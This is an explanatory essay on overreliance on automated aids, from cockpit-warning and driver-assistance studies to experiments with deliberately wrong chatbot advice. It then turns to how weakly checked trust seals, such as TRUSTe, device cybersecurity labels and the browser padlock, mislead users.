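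The fuller results in Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, are more favorable to the computer. Eighty students each had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half the students, a computer announced the events and recommended responses. It handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The researchers had told these students that the computer was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

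Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Across all 100 events, however, they averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

These totals imply that, with the computer, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The aid therefore helped on balance if all errors matter equally. But if the events that an aid misses are the ones that bring down the aircraft, six extra errors could easily outweigh 11 extra correct responses.

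On average, the students underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed about two fifths of the events it failed to announce. Their problem differs from that of a shopper who believes compliance is 90% when it is 30%, and correcting their beliefs would not have fixed it. The students who felt most strongly that the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

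Skitka also tested several remedies on another 144 students, all of whom had the computer, so this second experiment had no unaided baseline. Neither a second crew member, instructions to verify every recommendation, nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. That difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check.

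### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared the results of many such experiments and proposed a level of reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cites their work for a threshold of 70% to 75%.

The evidence for that number is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) did a more rigorous version of the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*, using 12 studies that all compared people with and without an aid. Their best estimate was 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. An aid that is right 60% of the time could therefore either help or harm.

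Reliability also depends on what one counts. Rein and colleagues assessed a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted each time it correctly stayed silent as a success, and below the whole interval when they left those times out. Counting correct silence can be badly misleading. For example, a smoke alarm with no battery would be right 99.9% of the time in a house that has a fire on one day in 1,000.

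A single threshold is also unlikely to fit every task, because people differ in how well they do without help. Let G be the improvement in a person's accuracy when the aid is right, and L the drop when it is wrong, both compared with working alone. If the aid is right in a share q of uses, it lowers average accuracy when (1 − q)L is greater than qG, which gives

q < L / (G + L)

In Skitka's experiment, G was about 13 percentage points and L about 52, so the threshold is 80%. It is high because the students did well without the computer, so they had little to gain from it. This calculation assumes that they would have relied on a worse computer just as much, and they might not have.

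Researchers have found that people rely too much on some automated aids and too little on others. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, an article on diagnostic aids, people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but may keep using one that is right less than about 75% of the time even when they would do better to ignore it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on good aids more than poor ones, but still less than they should. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged signals with and without a fairly accurate aid. They used the aid so poorly that they performed far less efficiently than pairs of people working together. Perhaps people expect machines to be perfect and overreact when they see one make a mistake. If so, they would not react this way to an aid whose mistakes they never saw.

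### Partly automated driving

More than half of the new car models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver watches the road. These drivers are in much the same position as Skitka's students, except that they use the system for years.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2024) describes two month-long studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when they drove unassisted. Two of the three groups also became more distracted in the second half of the month. However, the drivers chose when to switch the automation on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat.

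The other study followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, which reminded them to pay attention when it did not detect their hands on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to stop the alert by nudging the wheel, so they avoided the stronger warnings even as they paid less attention to the road.

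Drivers may become complacent only after they get used to a system. In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), people at first showed signs of paying more attention to their surroundings with partial automation than without it. After six weeks of practice, their attention under automation had fallen significantly, at least on easier roads. A short test of a new safety system could miss this change.

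It is less clear whether the loss of attention causes more crashes overall. IIHS (2024) compared cars with and without partial automation, using insurance claims and police records. Compared with cars that had no crash-avoidance features, Nissan Rogues with only collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and Rogues that had partial automation as well had 62% fewer. But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use partial automation. Better headlights probably explain part of the difference. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

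These figures also do not show that partial automation *increases* crashes. The records do not include whether the system was on at the time, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019. The technology might have no effect on safety, or it might prevent some crashes and cause a similar number by making drivers less attentive.

Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety found up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes among cars that had it. It brakes only in an emergency and leaves ordinary driving to the driver, so she has little reason to stop paying attention and is probably still watching the road if it fails.

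Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show what can happen when a driver isn't watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E in its hands-free mode, BlueCruise. In San Antonio, the driver was using the car's touchscreen and glancing up briefly. Each glance reset the timer that should have warned him about distraction. A car ahead changed lanes to avoid a stationary Honda. Neither the driver nor the Ford braked, and the Ford hit the Honda at about 75 miles an hour.

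In Philadelphia, another Ford killed two people, and again neither the driver nor the car braked. The NTSB blamed alcohol, probable phone use and a speed about 27 miles an hour over the limit, as well as automation.

The two crashes show why experience with these systems can be a poor guide to their limits, though they can't show how often drivers rely on them too heavily. The NTSB concluded that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed in the dark. Someone might use hands-free driving for months before meeting that situation. The NTSB called for better systems to detect distracted drivers and for federal performance standards for partial automation.

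### People checking AI advice

Recent experiments on AI advice test how people respond to wrong advice more often than they test whether people would do better with no AI at all. Shaw and Nave tested both. They gave 359 people seven reasoning problems designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either the correct answer or a confident explanation of that wrong one.

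People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about 80% of the time. People with access to the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

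Yet the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, higher than the score of people working alone. Here G is about 25 percentage points and L about 14, so by the formula above the chatbot would lower average accuracy only if it were right less than 36% of the time. That threshold is less than half the one in Skitka's experiment. The problems were hard enough that people had a lot to gain from even unreliable advice. A professional who rarely makes mistakes has much less to gain, and the same chatbot might well make her work worse.

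Wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, each with a group that had no AI. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and deliberately used a model that nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% with AI access, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

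Paying for accuracy helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice less often and their share of correct answers rose to 17%, still well below the 33% that people without AI achieved for the same payments. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and without these payments the share of people declining to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

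These results do not show that people are worse off with AI in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model could not answer. Three stronger models they tried all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Better models make such failures less common, but a user who receives a fluent wrong answer still has few signs that it is wrong.

Experiments on writing provide less evidence about how people would do without AI. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 196 students reviewed AI suggestions, some of which contained deliberate flaws such as invalid inferences. Some students had to justify each decision in writing, some simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, and others could accept suggestions in batches. Comparing these groups can show which way of reviewing works best, but not whether the students would have written better without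 AI suggestions, because all of them saw some. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has the same limitation, because its baseline group also received AI output, but without any prompt to think critically. People prompted to examine the AI's assumptions were not clearly more accurate than that group at judging whether the output contained errors.

### Rare failures that nobody announces

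When a system fails often and visibly, users have regular reasons to check it and may learn where it is weak. If it fails badly enough, they can limit the harm by going back to doing the task themselves. Rare failures give them fewer reasons to check and fewer chances to learn. If a failure also looks like normal operation, users may not discover it even afterwards, and so count the result as another success.

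The experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh supports only part of this explanation, because it tested the effect of constant reliability, not of rare failures. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* offers some evidence about rare failures. Among people who received the most detailed explanations of an aid's advice, those with the more reliable aid were less likely to reject incorrect advice. The difference was modest, and reliability had no significant effect on such rejections in the experiment as a whole.

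Even if each rare failure is more dangerous, there are fewer of them. The total harm depends on whether people stop checking faster than the system improves, as these invented figures show:

| Failures per 100 uses | Share that users catch | Uncaught failures per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

Reducing failures from 20 to 5 per 100 uses makes users worse off here, because they caught nearly all of the 20 but catch only half of the 5. Suppose people would make one error per 100 uses without the system. The system then leaves them worse off in the first two rows and slightly better off in the third, where they hardly check at all. Raising compliance from 80% to 95% through stricter enforcement could therefore increase the harm, unless enforcement raises compliance further or the product tells users when it has failed.

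## Certificates that attract the least trustworthy applicants

Most people cannot tell whether an online shop will sell their email address or whether a free program contains spyware, so they may rely on a certification mark, assuming somebody else has checked. But checking costs money, and a certifier typically earns a fee for each company it approves and nothing for refusing one. If it checks too little, companies with its mark can be less trustworthy on average than companies without it.

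When checks are weak, worse applicants tend to seek a certificate more often than better ones. Economists call this adverse selection. It can also occur in insurance, where bad drivers may want more cover than good ones.

### Who gains most from an easy seal

The working draft of *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) models a website's decision to buy a seal. The seal's yearly value is the number of visitors, times the fraction who believe in seals, times the increase in their chance of buying, times the profit on each sale. The site buys the seal if it is worth more than it costs.

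In an invented example, two little-known shops each have 100,000 visitors a year. A fifth of the visitors trust seals, and a seal makes those people one percentage point more likely to buy, which adds 200 sales a year at each shop. The honest shop earns $20 a sale, so the seal is worth $4,000 a year to it. The dishonest shop earns $60 a sale because it sends out shoddy goods and sells its customers' addresses, so the seal is worth $12,000 a year to it. If the seal costs $6,000 a year, only the dishonest shop buys it. A famous shop may not buy one either, because its visitors already trust it.

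With proper checks, the dishonest shop would have to give up its extra profit to qualify, so the seal would be worth no more to it than to its honest rival.

### When a seal is good news

The published version, Edelman (2009), uses Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should raise a shopper's opinion of a site. Let p be the fraction of all sites that are trustworthy, s the fraction of trustworthy sites that have a seal, and u the fraction of untrustworthy sites that have one. The fraction of sealed sites that are trustworthy is then

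sp / [sp + u(1 − p)]

The seal is good news if this is greater than p. Dividing both sides by p and multiplying by the denominator gives

s > sp + u(1 − p)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the rates at which trustworthy and untrustworthy sites get seals. The trustworthy sites' rate can exceed that average only if it exceeds the untrustworthy sites' rate, so the condition becomes

s > u

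A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. The same is true of any mark, including the security labels now on internet-connected devices.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sites are trustworthy. If a strict certifier gives its seal to 30% of the trustworthy sites and 10% of the others, 270 of its 280 sealed sites are trustworthy. That is 96%, better than the 90% chance a shopper would have by picking a site at random. If a lax certifier seals 10% of the trustworthy sites and 30% of the others, only 90 of its 120 sealed sites are trustworthy. That is 75%, so a shopper would do better to ignore the seal.

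The lax certifier could reach that result without rejecting a single trustworthy site. Suppose that 90 trustworthy sites and 60 untrustworthy ones apply, and that it accepts all of the trustworthy sites and half of the others. It correctly rejects a fifth of its applicants, but its sealed sites are still less trustworthy than average because so many untrustworthy sites applied.

### The TRUSTe and BBBOnline seals

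Edelman tested the condition on about 529,000 popular websites, using a list from a large American internet provider. He focused mainly on TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices. He judged sites' trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave a new email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. The software also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests covered scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had some stake in the credibility of its ratings.

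Of the 924 sites on the list with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so its seal did not meet the condition.

The gap remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which had more ways to fail the tests. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the sealed ones still did significantly worse, but the gap was smaller. His coefficients imply that they were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as unsealed ones, rather than more than twice as likely. Part of the overall gap is therefore probably due to the kind of site that seeks a seal rather than to dishonesty.

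BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal connected with the Better Business Bureau, did better. Only three of its 287 sites, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites there would have been seven, but the difference is not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also holds among complex sites, but his table gives a negative coefficient there, which may be a misprint. BBBOnline's seal therefore showed no clear sign of adverse selection, but the evidence that it picked out better sites is weak.

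BBBOnline was stricter than TRUSTe. Its applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. Both charged fees, up to $7,000 a year at BBBOnline and $7,999 at TRUSTe, so taking money from applicants does not in itself make a seal worthless. But BBBOnline's thorough checks were slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

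TRUSTe rarely acted against its members. According to its own reports, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its operations, privacy statement or privacy practices. No complaint led to an on-site audit or the loss of a seal. A 2006 fact sheet listed two revocations in ten years. Edelman rejects the explanation that revocations were rare because TRUSTe's strictness deterred bad sites from applying, since TRUSTe had a small staff and outsiders had uncovered the violations.

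He calls certifiers like TRUSTe "captured", meaning that they depend on the companies they are supposed to judge. A certifier that enforces its rules strictly may lose renewals and discourage new applicants.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion and called its own process rigorous. It wrote that, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site that did had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also wrote that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public termination of Gratis Internet. This claim about sanctions is hard to reconcile with the published complaint reports. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in 2004, before New York's attorney general found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

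The 12% figure does not rule out adverse selection. The lax certifier in the example above rejected 20% of its applicants, yet the sites it certified were still worse than average, so a rejection rate means little unless we know who applied. The claim about required changes is more relevant. If those changes made sites safer, the seal did some good even if its members were still worse than other sites. However, TRUSTe did not report what the changes were, and they could have ranged from a new security system to a reworded privacy policy.

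TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not "an authority on privacy". This is fair, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict software downloads or the number of emails a site could send. One member, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts and had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses. A single sign-up there brought 485 emails a week. A site like that might have complied fully with TRUSTe's rules, so the 5.4% doesn't measure how many members broke them.

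It does measure how often the seal appeared on sites most users would want to avoid. Edelman argues that this is what matters, because users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. The web-seal research cited in the robo-adviser paper supports him, since a seal for business and security practices also raised shoppers' expectations of the goods.

Studies of privacy itself have had mixed results. Edelman cites a 2002 study by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection. But a 2003 study by Karim Jamal and colleagues, which covered only 34 well-known sites, found that certifications tended to deliver what they promised.

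A later test involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an American law that lets approved private certifiers vouch for compliance. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, ran automated tests on 5,855 popular free children's apps and found that most potentially violated the law. The 237 certified apps did little better than the rest and in some respects worse, according to Nazerian (2018), in *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think*. Parents can therefore learn almost nothing from such a seal, but it is not clearly a sign that an app is worse. An article from Bloomberg Law defends the certifiers and objects that one of the researchers, Serge Egelman, had founded a company that sells such tests.

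TRUSTe also disputed Edelman's four example sites, saying that two had left the programme and that a third, FunWebProducts, had been on its member list only because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its certificate for at least 13 months, and that TRUSTe's list also included six near-identical sites from the owner of FunWebProducts. If all seven listings were errors and all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, TRUSTe's rate would fall from 5.4% to 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

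### The missed annual reviews

In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every sealholder each year, but according to the FTC, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, also alleges that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies called it a non-profit.

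TRUSTe paid $200,000 and said it regretted not living up to its own standards, Fox Business reported. The FTC (2015) voted 5-0 to approve the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and requires more detailed reports on its children's privacy seal.

The case confirms that TRUSTe checked less than it promised, but the FTC did not say how many of the unreviewed companies had broken the rules. The FTC counted missed reviews, and one company could account for several, so *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) is wrong to imply that the FTC counted 1,000 unreviewed websites.

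Similar complaints have since arisen about certificates that businesses use to judge each other. In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that automates security compliance, of fabricating evidence for its customers' certificates and sending the customers to auditors who rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve offered free repeat audits and dropped some auditing firms, and one of its executives said it "grew too fast and fell short" of its standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. Even if true, the allegations show only that certification was lax. Testing for adverse selection would require comparing Delve's customers with similar companies that went elsewhere.

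### Why a worthless seal can last

If users knew that a seal meant nothing, they would ignore it, and sites would stop paying for it. Yet TRUSTe was still selling privacy seals years after Edelman's study. He offers several explanations in his 2006 draft.

A certifier can live off an early good reputation while users slowly learn that its standards have dropped. Suppose that it ranks companies from 0 to 1 by quality and at first certifies only those above 0.9. It then lowers the cut-off to 0.3. Each year, users form a new opinion of the cut-off by giving 90% weight to what they believed before and 10% to the true figure. After n years they believe that it is

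0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

If users trust the seal as long as they think the cut-off is at least 0.5, they keep trusting it for ten years, during which the certifier can sell seven times as many seals as before. If they gave equal weight to old beliefs and new evidence, they would trust it for only one year.

Real users may learn slowly because they cannot easily trace the harm. Someone who starts getting junk mail in March may not connect it with a form she filled out the previous autumn, let alone with the seal beside the form.

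TRUSTe's membership fits this account fairly well. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison, apparently because it covers all members, not just those on the internet provider's list. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so he could have missed some that misbehaved in 1998 and had since reformed.

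Slow learning alone does not make sealed companies *worse* than others. In the example, even the lowered cut-off keeps out the worst 30%. Sealed companies become worse only if good companies also go without the seal, as the honest shop did when the seal cost more than it was worth.

A worthless seal can survive even after experienced users have learned not to trust it, as long as enough new users who still trust it keep arriving. Four fifths of the dishonest shop's visitors ignored its seal, but the shop still made a profit on the rest. Edelman adds that the large companies that founded TRUSTe might keep supporting it while it helped them with regulators.

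In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that those who were sceptical of a seal mistrusted the company that displayed it and felt less protected. A certifier that loses its reputation can therefore also hurt the honest companies it certifies.

### Whether users were worse off

TRUSTe's seal harmed people only if it changed what they did, and Edelman's figures do not show that by themselves. He compared sealed sites with unsealed ones, but the right comparison is with a world without seals, where the 50 untrustworthy sites might have been just as untrustworthy and drawn just as many visitors. He also counted sites rather than visits. A shopper who knew his results could even have used the seal as a mild warning.

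Seals affect what people buy. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* analyses a randomised experiment covering 9,098 shopping sessions at an online retailer, in which an assurance seal made shoppers more likely to complete a purchase. Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, used similar experiments at 493 retailers and found that seals worked best for small retailers and new shoppers, where shoppers have the least other information to go on. Displaying more than two seals could reduce purchases. A large seal provider with an obvious interest in the results ran the experiments in both studies. Hui and Liu (2022) had a more independent test, a system glitch that removed a quality certificate from every eBay listing, and concluded that such certificates increase sales from search advertisements.

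These experiments measured purchases, not harm, and the effect on users depends on what they would otherwise have done. Suppose buyers spread their purchases evenly across sites and a seal draws 1,000 purchases away from unsealed sites. At the rates in Edelman's study, about 54 of those purchases go to untrustworthy sites, compared with 25 without the seal. But if the buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, the seal adds about 54 purchases from untrustworthy sites and 946 from trustworthy ones. Users are then worse off overall only if the bad purchases harm them more than the good ones benefit them. Edelman thinks fear of fraud makes people too cautious online.

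A seal may also make people less careful on sites they would have used anyway. For example, they may install a program without looking it up first. If the certifier did not make the site safer, the effectiveness e in the break-even formula is zero, and any loss of care raises the risk. None of the experiments measured this loss of care.

The seals may also have hurt users who never noticed them, by taking the place of government rules that would have worked better. The companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the privacy rules the FTC was threatening to impose, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Nobody knows whether such rules would have worked better, and Edelman doubted that the government could police more than a small share of bad sites.

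## Cybersecurity labels in use today and what buyers read into them

Buyers who rely on security labels for devices and companies have much the same problem as the shoppers who relied on TRUSTe. A doorbell camera with a weak password looks just like a secure one. It may keep working normally after a hacker takes it over, so its owner rarely finds out whether she was right to trust the label.

Four government-backed marks differ widely in what somebody checks before a buyer sees them.

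| Mark | What it covers | Who checks | How long it lasts | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Minimum security of wireless consumer devices | An approved laboratory | Three years, under the current proposal | 20 days to fix the fault, then loss of the mark |
| CE marking under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Security of hardware and software, including later repairs | Usually the maker | No expiry date, but the maker must usually fix flaws for at least five years | Authorities can order a repair, withdrawal or recall |
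| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | Four levels of device security | The maker at the lower two levels, a laboratory at the upper two | As long as the maker supports the device, up to three years | The government agency can revoke the label |
| UK Cyber Essentials | Five basic protections in an organisation's own systems | An assessor, who runs technical tests only at the higher level | 12 months | No certificate until the organisation fixes the problem |

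The first three labels cover products. Cyber Essentials covers the computers and accounts that an organisation itself uses, so a certified camera company may still sell an insecure camera.

### The American and European marks

No product carries the Cyber Trust Mark yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, adopted the rules in 2024, but the company it had picked to run the programme withdrew amid concerns about its ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) announced ioXt as the replacement, which already certifies devices under its own scheme. In October, DiMolfetta's *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (2026) reported that the commissioner in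 charge hoped to get labelled products to shoppers within a year. The required security controls, the tests and the public register are still unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program and Seeks Public Comment* (2026).

The FCC wants the mark to give buyers reasonable assurance of "at least a minimum level of cybersecurity", but the White House (2025), launching the programme, promised assurance that a device "is cybersafe". A device can meet a minimum standard and still be hacked by a determined attacker, so a buyer who takes the White House's description literally will expect too much.

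A code on the label will link to details such as how to change the default password and when the maker will stop issuing security updates. The linked information will not list flaws the maker has yet to fix, because the FCC accepted manufacturers' objections that such a list would tip off attackers and discourage companies from joining the program. That choice is reasonable, but a buyer who scans the code may still not learn about a serious known flaw.

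How long the label should last before renewal is still in dispute. A committee of stakeholders recommended five years to reduce the burden on manufacturers, while the FCC's security bureau prefers three because threats change quickly, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC may also order more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and products for children. The agency is taking comments until 23 December. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists among the open questions how products will be monitored after sale and how noncompliant ones will be handled.

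In the earlier break-even example, a standard did harm if fewer than about 52% of products complied, so the time between label renewals could matter. If every labelled device complies at first and 10% of the original group fall behind new threats each year, 70% still comply just before a three-year renewal, but only 50% do just before a five-year renewal. The second figure is slightly below the break-even share. These numbers are invented, and devices that receive good updates might not fall behind at all.

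Applicants will have to declare under penalty of perjury that their product meets the requirements, and the organisations that grant the label will test samples of labelled products after sale. The FCC also declined to shield participating companies from lawsuits, as Wiley points out. This could discourage makers of insecure products, who have more to fear from a court, but it could also put off careful companies with a lot of money to lose.

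European shoppers have seen the CE mark for decades on toys, electrical goods and much else. Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), it will also mean that a product meets cybersecurity requirements, including secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. But the main duties apply only from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. A CE mark on a baby monitor today may show that it meets narrower security rules for wireless equipment, which took effect in August 2025, but not that it meets the new Act. After the 2027 deadline, shops will still be able to sell older stock with an identical mark.

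The CE mark usually doesn't mean that an outsider tested the product. *How to obtain the CE marking*, an independent guide on cyberresilienceact.eu, says most manufacturers may assess their own products. Some riskier products need an outside assessment. According to Sorena, another guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, the mark is the manufacturer's own statement, not an approval from the authorities.

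The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty can reduce harm whether or not shoppers understand the mark.

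### The Singaporean and British marks

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has run its labelling scheme since October 2020. At the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password and receiving software updates. At the second, it also declares that it considered security throughout the design. At the third, a laboratory analyses the device's software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth, testers try to break in. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore must have a label.

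Buyers who know the levels can therefore tell a maker's promise from a laboratory's test, but those who know only that the government issues the label might assume that it tests every product. The FCC considered using levels but chose a single yes-or-no label, which it considered simpler for shoppers. It also limited the label to wireless devices, rejecting a display maker's worry that this would imply that wired ones were insecure. In its order, the FCC defended this limit mainly on grounds of speed and offered no evidence of how buyers would react.

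Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now oversees Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that began in 2014. It requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who can use which accounts, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's computers. An organisation could therefore get the basic certificate with answers that are sincere but wrong, for example if the person filling in the form forgot about an old server.

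### The browser padlock

The browser padlock is the best-documented case of users reading too much into a security mark. For many years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. Encryption stops other people on the network from reading or altering what the user sends. To get the certificate needed for the padlock, a site's owner usually has to prove only that she controls the address. A fraudster who registers an address that looks like a bank's can therefore get a genuine padlock.

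Many users thought the browser padlock meant more than it did. In a survey by the security company PhishLabs, more than 80% of respondents believed that a green padlock marked a site as legitimate or safe (Brian Krebs, *Half of all Phishing Sites Now Have the Padlock*, 2018). Google reported in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research correctly understood the icon's precise meaning. The other 89% did not necessarily all think it guaranteed that a site was honest, since some may have had no idea what it meant.

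Padlocks spread quickly among phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. PhishLabs found padlocks on 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and on 49% a year later. By the end of 2020 the share had reached 84%, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The certificates behind the padlock had become free and easy to get, for fraudsters as well as honest sites.

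By Edelman's condition, the padlock was a sign of honesty only while honest sites had it more often than phishing sites. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported encryption, according to Google. If 2% of phishing sites did (an invented figure), a padlock would have multiplied the odds that a site was honest by seven. By 2023, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used encryption, and so did nearly all phishing sites, so the padlock was almost useless for telling honest sites from phishing sites.

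Users were mistaken about what the padlock standard covered, and this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Nearly every site with a padlock did have an encrypted connection, so the compliance share was close to 100%.

It is harder to show that the mistake led people to give away passwords they would otherwise have kept. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking tasks and then removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and nobody withheld a password. People who don't notice that a padlock is missing probably don't rely on it much. The padlock may still have reassured the more careful users who looked for it, and a laboratory study could miss them because participants may feel safer there than at home.

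In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders, which opens a site's settings and doesn't suggest that the site is safe. It continued to label unencrypted sites "Not secure". Because encryption is now almost universal, warning users about unencrypted sites is more useful than marking encrypted ones.

Even the padlock's narrow guarantee depends on certificate authorities checking who controls an address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from the internet company Cloudflare, which owns the address. Cloudflare uses it for a service that tells people's devices where to find websites. An attacker with one of these certificates and a suitable position on the network could have impersonated the service to software that trusted Fina.

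Cloudflare (2025) described the case in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Microsoft's Windows trusted Fina, but Firefox, Apple's Safari and Chrome, when using its own list of authorities, did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but they had been in public logs for months before anyone raised the alarm, and Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring should have caught them. Because the certifier acknowledged the error, this case is not in dispute, unlike the accusations against Delve.

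### What buyers infer from device labels

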